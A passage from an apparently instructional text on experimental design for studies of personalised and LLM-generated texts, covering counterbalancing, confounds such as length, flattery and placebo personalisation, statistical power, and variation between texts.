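Showing each option first equally often overall is not enough if position is correlated with something else that could affect people's choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people compare pairs of replies from language models. People preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with the rest tied. They may have favoured whichever reply they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Wang and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The second replies also received higher helpfulness scores, but this doesn't settle the question, because the same people gave the scores while looking at both replies, so position could have affected the scores too.

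The walking-group researchers could create the same problem by accident. Suppose they generate several tailored invitations and the best one mostly appears on the right. Its quality would look like a bias toward the right, and a real bias toward the right would make the invitation seem better than it is. Each text should therefore appear on both sides about equally often.

Position can also bias comparisons between topics. If the tailored text is always on the right for the walk and on the left for the cookery class, people who favour the right will seem to want tailored invitations to walks and generic ones to classes. The overall share would still be balanced, but any comparison between the two activities would be wrong.

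Caffier and colleagues addressed several of these problems. Besides rotating the charities, they randomized the order of the donation posts and used two versions of each kind of post for each charity, so that no result depended on a single text. They also required participants to use a computer. A phone may stack side-by-side options vertically, so "left" and "right" would no longer describe what people saw.

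The order of the tasks also needs balancing. In the regulation survey, people answered sets of questions about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. Their preference for rules written by governments instead of technology firms was 4.0 points stronger in the second set than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Their preference for safety over innovation did not change significantly. If every participant had considered warfare last, some of the shift toward government rules could have looked like an opinion about warfare.

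### A procedure for the walking group

Both members of a yoked pair should see the tailored invitation on the same side, so that they differ only in whether it is based on their own profile. The researchers use a shuffled list to put the tailored invitation on the left for five of the ten pairs with the extravert in the experimental group, and on the right for the other five. They do the same for the ten pairs with the introvert in the experimental group. This balances position among the introverts and among the extraverts in each group.

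People who drop out can upset the balance. If someone leaves before choosing, a replacement with similar scores should receive the same invitation on the same side. The researchers should report how many people chose from each arrangement, since this may differ from the number planned.

If each person makes two choices, one about walks and one about cookery, the tailored text should be on the left for one choice and on the right for the other. There are two possible starting sides, two orders of activities and two orders of conditions, as described earlier, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, with five people in each. For a longer series of choices, shuffling the sides is better than strictly alternating them, because people might notice the alternation.

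With three or more options, researchers can use a Latin square, a grid in which every option appears once in each row and once in each column. Suppose each person saw three invitations at once:

| Version | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tailored | Mismatched | Generic |
| 2 | Mismatched | Generic | Tailored |
| 3 | Generic | Tailored | Mismatched |

Each invitation appears once in each position, but someone reading from left to right would see the mismatched invitation right after the tailored one in two versions and would never see the generic one right after it. The comparison could therefore still be unfair, because reading one invitation can affect how people judge the next.

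A Williams design solves this by making every option follow every other option equally often. *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability* recommends such designs for tasting studies. Three options require all six possible orders, so each group should have 18 or 24 people instead of 20. Four options need only four orders, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, with five people in each.

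### Including position in the analysis

The researchers should record where each text appeared for each person, because they can then estimate the position bias and separate it from the preference. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) describes a model with a term for a general preference for one side. For the walking group, a simple version is

log-odds of choosing the right-hand text = *m* + *bx*

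where *x* is 1 if the tailored text is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The term *m* measures the pull of the right-hand side, and *b* measures the preference for the tailored text. With more positions, the model needs more terms. *Stated Choice Experiments Book Chapter* (2021) advises adding a constant for every position except one, which serves as the baseline.

Suppose the 14 people in the experimental group who chose the tailored invitation were 8 of the 10 who saw it on the right and 6 of the 10 who saw it on the left. The odds of choosing it are then 4 to 1 on the right and 1.5 to 1 on the left. Averaging the two log-odds gives *b* = 0.90, which corresponds to a choice share of 71%, compared with the raw 70%. Half the difference between the log-odds gives *m* = 0.49, so someone with no preference would pick the right-hand text about 62% of the time. The difference between eight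 and six could easily be due to chance, so it is better to estimate *m* from all forty people.

In the earlier example with an 80/20 bias, this method would recover the true share of 60% from the average of 56.5%. It works only if position shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. If the bias came from people who always click the option on the right, the method would give about 56%, which is still too low.

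Researchers can also test whether position matters at all. In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) assume that swapping left and right would not change which option anyone chose. They generate many random versions of the data consistent with this assumption and check whether the real data look unusual by comparison. When Clayton and colleagues applied the test to their eight repeated political studies, five showed a clearly significant order effect and a sixth was borderline. A study of 40 people could easily miss an effect of this size, so a non-significant result is no reason to skip counterbalancing.

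In a well-balanced study, adding position to the analysis should barely change the main result. In the first study by Caffier and colleagues, donations fell by about 0.05 cents for each place down the page, or about a quarter of a cent from the first post to the sixth, perhaps because people had less of their bonus left by the time they reached the lower posts. In the second study, position had no detectable effect on donations.

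The drop in the first study was larger than the advantage of model-written posts over human ones, so position alone could have produced that advantage if the model's posts had always been at the top. Because the order was random, accounting for position changed the estimated advantage only from 0.144 to 0.140 cents, and the estimate for mismatched posts only from −0.143 to −0.142 cents. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), neither accounting for position nor leaving out people who always chose the same side changed any estimated effect by more than 0.1 percentage points. If accounting for position changed the walking group's result much more than this, the researchers should first check whether the software had assigned the sides correctly.

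## Other reasons a tailored text may win

Counterbalancing stops position from favouring either text, but the texts may still differ in ways that have little to do with fit. A tailored invitation may be longer, more detailed or more flattering than the generic one, or the reader may like the idea that it is personal. A yoked control, which is a text tailored to someone else, accounts for whatever appeals equally to both people. Many experiments lack one, and it can't rule out explanations that depend on the match between text and reader. For example, an extravert may enjoy reading that she lights up a room, while an introvert may dislike the same compliment.

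### Length

Longer replies usually contain more information, so people may prefer them whether or not the content suits them. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each extra 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant would choose it as their favourite. The researchers focused on opening replies because cause and effect are harder to tell apart later in a conversation, when people may write more to a model they already like and so make the conversation longer.

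The base model's opening replies averaged 306 characters, compared with 355 for the two fine-tuned models and 262 for the model with the participant's details in its prompt. Applying the 1.57 figure to these differences gives a rough estimate of how much length could explain.

| Model | Length compared with the base model | Odds of being the favourite, relative to the base model | Odds that length alone would predict |
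|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | +49 characters | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | +49 characters | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Prompted with the participant's profile | −44 characters | 0.80 | 0.82 |

On the log-odds scale, length would account for nearly 60% of the individually tuned model's advantage and about 80% of the pooled model's. These shares may be too high, because longer replies could also have been better in other ways. The 49-character figure is also an average across the two tuned models.

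When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, both tuned models' advantages shrank, the pooled model's more than the individually tuned model's. The individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the base model in opening choices, final rankings and ratings. Kirk and colleagues conclude that adapting to the individual helps in ways that length does not explain. But some of this advantage could still come from general quality, so comparing the individually tuned model with the pooled one at equal length would be a better test of fit to the individual.

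Researchers can avoid having to adjust for length by matching it when they generate the texts. Setting only a maximum length is not enough. When Kirk and colleagues collected the ratings they later used for training, they told every model to keep replies under 50 words. The models tuned on those ratings still wrote longer replies than the base model, perhaps because people had favoured the longer replies within the limit. For the walking group, the researchers could accept only invitations of 75 to 85 words and replace any others with new ones from the same prompt.

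When the length is fixed, a sentence about the reader's love of quiet takes the place of one about parking. A comparison at a fixed length therefore shows whether tailoring is a good use of 80 words, while one at a free length shows what the organisers would get if they just gave the model the profiles. To learn about both, the researchers could produce tailored and generic invitations at 50 and 100 words and compare them at each length.

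### Specific detail and the limit of adjustment

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits: specificity, sycophancy (excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery), relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences) and opinionatedness (committing to clear positions). An invitation to walk for 45 minutes along the river at an easy pace, for example, is more specific than an invitation to a pleasant walk. Specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking each predicted higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for length. Opinionatedness had no detectable effect.

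| Trait | Increase in the tuned models' scores | Extra rating points (out of 100) per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 4 rating points, while the two tuned models averaged about 7 points more than the two untuned ones. The traits could therefore explain more than half of the gap if they caused the higher ratings. That is a big assumption, because the researchers did not vary the traits independently. GPT-5.4 gave similar scores when it repeated the task, but those scores could still be wrong.

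Adjusting for specificity in addition to length may underestimate the effect of tailoring, because tailoring may work by adding specific detail. Suppose a model that knows the reader mentions two facts the reader cares about, and readers choose its invitation 70% of the time entirely because of those facts. Among pairs of invitations with equal numbers of relevant facts, the choice share would be 50%. An analysis that adjusted for relevant detail would therefore find no effect of tailoring, even though using the readers' profiles raised the share from 50% to 70%. The problem is especially clear in PRISM-X, where the specificity scale ran from generic platitudes to "concrete, tailored content", so adjusting for it would remove some tailoring by definition.

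Adjustment can also make the comparison less fair. The few generic invitations that are as detailed as the tailored ones may be unusually good in other ways, and a statistical model can correct only for qualities that researchers have measured.

Readers may prefer a tailored invitation because it is more detailed. This is a rival explanation if the model could have supplied the detail without the profile. The researchers can test it by including the same list of facts about the walk in every prompt and requiring every invitation to use four of them. The tailored and generic invitations would then contain equal amounts of detail but differ in which facts the model chose. If readers no longer prefer the tailored invitations, the organisers can improve everyone's invitation by adding facts. If they still do, choosing the right facts for the reader probably matters.

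*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate these effects afterwards. Its 407 participants read an expert assessment of a fictional flood-barrier project and then questioned a chatbot that argued against the experts. The chatbot used the same arguments with everyone, but for half the participants it explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. Despite a fixed template, the personalized answers were about 21 words longer and easier to read.

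Adding analogies alone made the neutral chatbot less persuasive, so people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 fewer points out of 100. This effect was no longer significant once the analysis included length and readability. The extra words may have diluted the arguments, or the analogies may have put people off. Yazan and colleagues point out that the adjusted analysis can't distinguish these explanations, because the analogies also changed length and readability.

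### Flattery, agreement and warmth

A profile also gives a model something to praise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how people react to a chatbot that takes their side. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the commenters. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. In both, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality on average.

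The first of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, and Cheng and colleagues report that their results held for both styles. People therefore seem to like agreement whether or not the reply has a friendly manner. The replies used no information about the participants' personalities, so a preference for sycophantic text is not evidence that people prefer text tailored to their traits.

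Adding a profile can make a model more flattering even if the profile describes no real person. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, researchers added randomly chosen personas to requests for advice. Across nine models, the replies became more emotionally validating and more deferential, even though the researchers kept their lengths similar. But the models accepted the user's framing of a personal problem less often. An automated judge, rather than readers, made these comparisons.

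In the walking-group study, flattery of this general kind would appear in both the tailored and the mismatched invitations, so the yoked control would cancel out its effect, but not the effect of praise for traits the reader really has. The researchers could tell the model never to compliment the reader, in both the generic and tailored prompts, and have outsiders check the invitations. They could also add a generic invitation that flatters everyone, such as by telling readers they would be great company. If readers prefer it to the plain generic invitation by as much as they prefer the tailored one, flattery may be enough to explain the preference for tailored text.

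Warmth needs a similar check because readers can confuse it with tailoring. Yazan and colleagues also varied their chatbot's tone, giving half the participants answers with greetings, praise and emojis. Warmth on its own made the chatbot about 7 points less persuasive. Adding personal analogies to the warm answers brought persuasiveness back to roughly the level of the plain version, so the effect of one cue depended on the other. The analogies also made the neutral chatbot seem warmer, even though its instructions called for the same neutral tone. Researchers who varied only personal references could easily mistake the appeal of a friendlier tone for an effect of the references themselves. Because the warm answers included praise, Yazan and colleagues' experiment can't separate warmth from flattery.

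### Visible references to the reader

Health researchers distinguish between fitting a text to someone and telling them that it fits. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* gives using the reader's name and announcing that information is "especially designed for you" as examples of telling. An invitation can do either without the other. It could open with "Dear Maria" and continue with the same text everyone receives, or it could describe a quiet route for a quiet reader without mentioning her.

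Visible references to a reader's traits can attract attention and make a text seem relevant, but they may do harm when the profile is wrong. Caffier and colleagues suggest that this is why their mismatched donation appeals did worse than generic ones. Readers who notice that a message addresses someone else may find it less relevant than a generic one.

In placebo tailoring, researchers add personal references to a standard text without adapting its advice, which lets them measure the effect of the references alone. In *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, Webb (2005) sent 205 smokers either a standard booklet about quitting or a highly personalised placebo version. Smokers who received the placebo version rated its content more favourably and reported being readier to quit. If the advice in the personalised booklet had also been tailored, researchers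 could have found the same difference and attributed it to the advice.

For the walking group, the simplest solution is to extend the ban on naming traits so that it also covers readers' names and phrases such as "as someone who". If the organisers plan to use personal greetings anyway, the researchers should put the same greeting in the generic invitation.

### Why feeling personal and being preferred overlap

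As mentioned earlier, participants in PRISM-X picked the same opening reply as their favourite and as the most personalised in 79.4% of trials. Unrelated answers would have matched only about a quarter of the time. This strong overlap might suggest that people like a reply because it feels personal, but at least three other explanations would produce the same figure:

- People who like a reply may conclude that the model must know them.
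- Specific detail, or greater length, may make a reply both more likeable and more personal.
- Participants answered both questions about the same four replies before moving on, so the first answer may have influenced the second, or some people may have clicked twice on the same reply to save effort.

Some evidence supports the first of these. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment with fictitious predictions about the participants' own behaviour. Participants found positive predictions more personalised, valid and useful. Asking separate groups the two questions would stop one answer from influencing the other, but a shared cause such as detail could still lead both groups to favour the same replies.

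A better way to test whether people prefer a text because it feels personal, or the reverse, is to change how personal it feels and see whether preference changes too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, and each person discussed their relationships with it every day for five days. One chatbot had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third had no personal information.

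People rated both personalised chatbots as much more personalised than the third, by 0.79 and 0.67 standard deviations, but not as significantly more competent, useful or pleasant. Making a chatbot feel personal therefore doesn't automatically make people like it more. However, each person used only one chatbot, and people comparing them side by side might have shown a preference too small to appear in separate ratings.

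The first day's results also illustrate how a prompt can create what looks like an effect of tailoring. People using either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people using the ordinary one. But on that day the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, only instructions on how to personalise. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the difference.

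*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) kept more of the content fixed. In this experiment, 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. The researchers independently varied whether the chatbot matched its style to the person's personality and whether it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same. Participants noticed both kinds of personalisation, but neither detectably changed their ratings of the chatbot's likeability or response quality. Each of the four groups had 60 people, so the experiment could have missed modest differences.

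### The belief that a text is personal

Readers can also believe that a text is personal when it isn't. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported that he had given a group of students the same personality description, which each student thought was based on their own test results. On average, they rated it as highly accurate. The tendency to accept vague, general statements as personally accurate is called the Barnum or Forer effect. A sentence such as "You enjoy good company but sometimes need time to yourself" can seem personal because nearly everyone can think of an occasion that fits it.

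A tailored invitation may win because the profile prompts the model to write sentences about "people like you" that could fit many readers. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), people generally found fictitious predictions about themselves convincing, whether the predictions supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality test. A yoked control would expose this problem, because readers who don't match the profile would accept many of the same sentences.

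Other experiments have changed only what people believed they were getting. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some people that an adaptive AI system would help them solve word puzzles, but gave nobody any help. Those people expected to do better, and their expectations remained higher after they worked on the puzzles.

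*Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023) tested a false claim of personalisation more directly. The 85 participants received painful heat on their forearms and used a machine that supposedly relieved pain. Some were told that the experimenter had adjusted the machine to their genes and physiology, and the rest that it worked for people in general. When the machine was on, pain ratings fell by 5.8 points out of 100 in the first group and 1.4 points in the second.

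Both groups received roughly the same amount of explanation, so that cannot account for the difference. But only the first group watched the experimenter turn dials to match their supposed test results, which may have been more convincing than a line of text above an invitation. The study also measured pain relief, which is very different from a preference between two paragraphs.

Telling people that something is personalised can also put them off. The Intercept (2018) reports a Harvard experiment in which 449 people saw identical advertisements with different explanations for why they were shown them. People told that the advertiser had used their activity on other websites were about 24% less likely to be interested in buying the product or visiting the advertiser than people given no explanation. An explanation that cited their browsing on the same website had no such effect.

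### Crossing tailoring with the label

Researchers can separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of believing in it by varying the text and its label independently. In a two-by-two version of the walking-group study, everyone chooses between a test invitation and a standard generic one. The test invitation is either tailored or a second generic draft, and it is labeled either "We wrote this for everyone in the study" or "We wrote this using your questionnaire answers". The standard invitation always has the first label. The choice shares below are invented.

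| Test invitation | Label: for everyone | Label: from your answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 50%: the baseline, with no tailoring and no claim of it | 60%: the effect of belief alone |
| Tailored | 60%: the effect of tailoring when readers are told it is absent | 70%: both together |

In this example, tailoring adds 10 points under either label, and the label adds 10 points to either text. If the bottom-right share were 85%, the label and the tailoring would reinforce each other, perhaps because readers who expect a good fit look for one. If it were 60%, the label would add nothing to a text that already fits. A study without labels can't distinguish these possibilities. If its participants guess which invitation is tailored, its result could fall anywhere between the two figures in the bottom row.

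Researchers can separate fit from general quality by replacing the generic row with invitations written for each participant's yoked partner. The top-right group would then read a text about a stranger, labeled as based on their own answers. If they liked it as much as people like the texts written for them, the Barnum effect would be a serious alternative explanation to fit.

Existing experiments cover parts of this table. *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment* (Valle, Queen and colleagues, 2018) tested the tailored row with 1,945 people. Everyone received a health report based on their own answers. Some people read an introduction that described the report as tailored, while others read one that described it as a standard, research-based report. The description made no overall difference to how engaging people found the report or what they thought of its messages.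 But the contrast was weak. Everyone had just answered questions about their habits, and the page that led to the report called it personalised in both cases. Many of the people who read the "standard" description may therefore not have believed it.

The three main studies in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cover three of the four cells. Participants rated political advertisements that matched their level of openness, with and without a pop-up warning that the style seemed tailored to appeal to them, and unmatched advertisements without the warning. On a five-point scale, matched advertisements scored about 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than unmatched ones, and the warning lowered their scores by no more than about 0.06 points.

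The researchers suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them, which could have offset any annoyance. Showing the same warning with mismatched advertisements would help to test this. If the warning raised those advertisements' ratings, the claim of a match would be persuasive even when false.

Webb's experiment comes closest to a full crossing, although its tailored booklets only looked tailored. Before the booklets arrived, some smokers received a letter that raised their expectations of the kind they were about to get. The letters improved ratings of the content overall, so a promising introduction may help even when it doesn't claim that the text is personalised. The walking-group labels should therefore sound equally attractive. For example, the standard invitation could be described as one that many walkers have enjoyed, if that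 is true.

The researchers should also ask participants afterwards whether they believed the label. Since half of the labels are false, the researchers need ethical approval for the deception and must explain it to every participant at the end.

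## What small samples can and cannot show

Twenty people with no preference between two invitations usually won't split exactly 10 to 10. The controls described so far make the walking-group comparison fairer, but a few chance choices can still look like a preference. How uneven a split could be due to chance depends mainly on how many people choose.

### Fourteen choices out of twenty

Researchers often start with a *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least as uneven as the observed one if people had no preference. Twenty people choosing at random are like 20 coin tosses, which have 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 60,460, or about 5.8%, contain 14 or more heads. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles the probability, so 14 choices out of 20 give a *p*-value of about 0.115. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its *p*-value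 is below 0.05. The experimental group was one choice short of that threshold, since 15 out of 20 would give 0.041.

That test compares the experimental group with an even split, so it can't separate fit from quality. Estimating fit requires comparing the group's 14 tailored choices with the control group's 10. If chance alone had sorted those 24 choices into the two groups, a gap of four or more would appear about 33% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The experimental group would have needed 17 tailored choices to differ significantly from the control group's 10.

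Because the design yokes people in pairs, the researchers could instead use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs whose members chose differently. The result would still not be statistically significant. Even if only four pairs differed, all in the expected direction, the *p*-value would be 0.125.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% interval for the gap between the groups is approximately

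0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.20 ± 0.30

or from about −10 to +50 percentage points.

The study therefore leaves open whether people prefer invitations written for their own personality. The best estimate of the fit effect is still 20 points, but a true effect of 0 or 40 would not be surprising. The data are evidence against a large negative effect. The interval accounts only for chance, so any bias in the design would add to the uncertainty.

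### How many people would be enough

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To test one group's choice share against 50%, the number of people needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

where *p* is the true share. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% power. To compare two groups with true shares *p* and *c*, whose average is *a*, the number needed in each group is approximately

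*n* = (1.96 × √(2*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *c*(1 − *c*)))² / (*p* − *c*)²

| True share | One group, tested against 50% | Each of two groups, if the other's true share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 93 |
| 60% | 194 | 388 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,565 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Comparing two groups takes about four times as many people in total as testing one, because both shares are uncertain. These figures assume accurate trait scores and careful answers, and the errors described earlier can easily multiply the number of people needed.

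A true share of 60% may be optimistic. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's style affects its users, reports that earlier experiments typically found effects on trust and satisfaction of 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations. If people's opinions of two texts vary independently, such effects correspond to a choice share of about 57% to 61%. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the individually tuned model's implied share was 59% against the base model but only about 53% against the model tuned on pooled preferences. Detecting a 53% share would take about 2,200 people making one choice each.

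Some studies of personalisation are far smaller. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a personalised assistant with 34 people, who preferred its responses more often than the alternatives. With one choice per person, a sample of that size has 80% power to detect a preference only if about 73% or more of people truly prefer the personalised response.

Basing a sample size on a single published result can also leave a study too small. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) settled on 731 participants in five groups, taking its expected effect from one earlier experiment in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81%. If the true effect is two thirds as large, the study needs 2.25 times as many people for the same power. Its researchers did run a power analysis, however. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions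 of the Gold Standard*, reviewed how language-generation papers report human evaluations and found that such analyses were extremely rare.

A better design can sometimes help more than a larger sample. Suppose fit adds 20 percentage points and the researchers have only 40 people. With two groups of 20, they would find a significant gap less than a quarter of the time. They could instead use the earlier variant without generic text, in which all 40 people choose between an invitation written from their own profile and one written from their partner's. About 70% should then pick their own. A significant result requires at least 27 of the 40 to do so, which would happen about 70% of the time.

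### Why significant results exaggerate

With 20 people, a result is significant only if at least 15 (75%) choose the same kind of text. If the true share choosing the tailored text is 60%, 15 or more people will choose it about 13% of the time, and each of those results will overstate the true share by at least 15 percentage points.

| True share | Chance of a significant result with 20 people | Average share when the result significantly favours tailoring | Exaggeration of the distance from 50% |
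|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 77% | 5.4 times |
| 60% | 13% | 78% | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 42% | 80% | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 1.1 times |

In small samples, the average significant result is nearly the same whether the true share of people who prefer tailored text is 55% or 75%. A reader who sees only a published share of 78% therefore can't tell which is correct. If the true share is 55%, about one significant result in ten will also wrongly show a preference for generic text.

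In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend calculating the risk that an estimate points in the wrong direction and how much it is likely to exaggerate the effect. They find that exaggeration starts to be a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong direction when it falls below 10%. The effect size used in these calculations must come from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated.

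Their main example shows that a sample of thousands can still be too small. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-point difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015), but research on births suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the real difference were a full point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

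Statisticians disagree about how useful such calculations are. The 2014 article recommended them before and after data collection, but in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), the psychologist Daniël Lakens notes that Gelman has since described them as mainly rhetorical and not a method he would use in practice. The table above is a useful warning, but using it to correct a particular result requires a trustworthy outside estimate of the effect.

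### More choices from the same people

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers often ask each person to choose several times. Ten choices by one person tell them less than one choice by each of ten people, because someone who prefers tailored text once will probably prefer it again. If each person makes *m* choices and the correlation between two choices by the same person is *ρ*, the choices are worth

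total choices / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The table uses a correlation of 0.3.

| People | Choices each | Total choices | Equivalent independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

With 20 people, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67, however many choices each person makes. Asking each person for ten choices is still much better than asking for one, and it also shows how much people differ.

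The correlation between choices by the same reader depends on how much readers differ. It equals *V* / (*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the overall share of choices that favor the tailored text and *V* is the variance across readers in the probability of choosing it, as in the earlier section on forced choice. Suppose 20 people make 200 choices in total. If everyone has the same 60% chance of choosing the tailored text, the correlation is zero and the choices are as informative as 200 independent ones. If three fifths of people always choose the tailored text and the rest never do, the correlation is 1 and the choices are only as informative as 20 independent ones.

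*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* makes the same point about people who judge computer-written summaries. Its 2021 simulations kept the numbers of summaries and judgements fixed and varied the number of judges from 3 to 75. Statistical power dropped sharply when there were few judges.

A few participants can also dominate the results of a small study. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people each completed six persuasion trials, debating a chatbot in four and reading a fixed argument in two. Five participants accounted for 62.5% of the opinion shifts away from the position people were meant to adopt. Treating all 198 trials as independent would overstate how much evidence the study provides about people in general.

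### Effects on messages and effects on people

Collecting more ratings from each person helps a study compare messages rated by the same person, but not compare people with each other. The exercise-message study by Hofer and colleagues collected ratings of 2,345 messages from 90 people, about 26 per person. Their statistical model made both comparisons separately. At the message level, it compared messages written with the reader's personality scores to other messages that the same person rated. At the person level, it compared people who happened to receive a larger share of such messages with those who received a smaller share.

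The message-level comparison is within-subjects, so every extra message makes it more precise. It found no detectable effect, and the estimates for all 17 outcomes were close to zero. This is much better evidence that personality scores add little to a single message than a non-significant result from 20 choices would be.

The person-level comparison did find associations for 14 of the 17 outcomes, but its sample size is 90 people, no matter how many messages each person rated. For all but one outcome, stable differences between people accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings. The outcomes also overlap, since someone who finds messages appropriate will probably find them effective too, so the 14 associations are not independent of each other. Hofer and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests.

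The size of the associations is another reason for doubt. The share of messages written with personality scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which is less than one message in 26. The quarter of people with the highest share had about three more of these messages than the quarter with the lowest, yet the statistical model predicted that their ratings would be roughly 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale for most measures of quality. Three extra messages are unlikely to have improved someone's opinion of the whole set this much if those messages were no better than the rest. Hofer and colleagues suggest the benefits of a familiar style may build up over time, but they acknowledge other explanations and call for studies that assign the share at random.

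### Why the number of texts matters too

A study that shows thousands of people the same pair of texts has a sample of only one pair. Suppose people choose the tailored text 60% of the time on average across all the pairs a model could write, but the true share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The true share would then be below 50% for about one pair in six. With unlimited participants, the study would measure the share for its one pair perfectly, but the average across pairs would remain highly uncertain.

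With *k* pairs of texts and *N* people who each make one choice, the standard error of the overall share is approximately

√(0.10² / *k* + 0.25 / *N*)

where 0.10 is the variation between pairs. More people shrink only the second term. Even with an unlimited number of people, the study therefore has a maximum power that depends on how many pairs it uses.

| Pairs of texts | Maximum power to detect an average share of 60% |
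|---|---|
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 99% |

These figures apply when the researchers estimate the variation between pairs from their own data, which they can't do with a single pair.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark made an influential version of this argument about experiments that drew conclusions about language in general from a small set of words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that common tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* adds that a replication should use new texts as well as new people, and often more texts than the original. If the original result depended on a lucky choice of invitation, a replication that reused the invitation would have the same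 flaw.

The walking-group study has twenty tailored invitations, one for each yoked pair, but only one generic invitation, so both groups' choice shares depend heavily on how good that one draft is. The researchers could use ten generic drafts instead and show each to two people per group. All the invitations are also for the same activity, so the result might not apply to choirs or cookery classes.

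Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the tradition that followed Clark. He argues that researchers should choose texts that help them rule out other explanations, because they can't draw a random sample of all possible texts. He says five to ten such texts can be more than enough. He also recommends plotting the result for each text, because an average can hide differences between them.

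In one of his examples, people read 20 pairs of stories about secret misdeeds and judged whether it was acceptable to reveal them. On average, people found it more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, and people may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him. A similar graph for the walking group might show that people prefer tailored invitations only when those invitations mention a quiet route, which the organisers could then mention to everyone.

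Researchers who need many texts can give each person only some of them. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* discusses this approach and notes that small effects may require more than 100 items, which would tire participants if each saw them all.

### A model with people and texts

Researchers can allow for both kinds of variation in a single analysis. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* distinguishes crossed designs, such as one in which everyone reads the same set of texts, from nested ones, such as one in which each person has their own. For repeated choices in the walking-group study, a suitable model is

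log-odds of choosing the tailored text = *a* + *f* × own + *mx* + person + text

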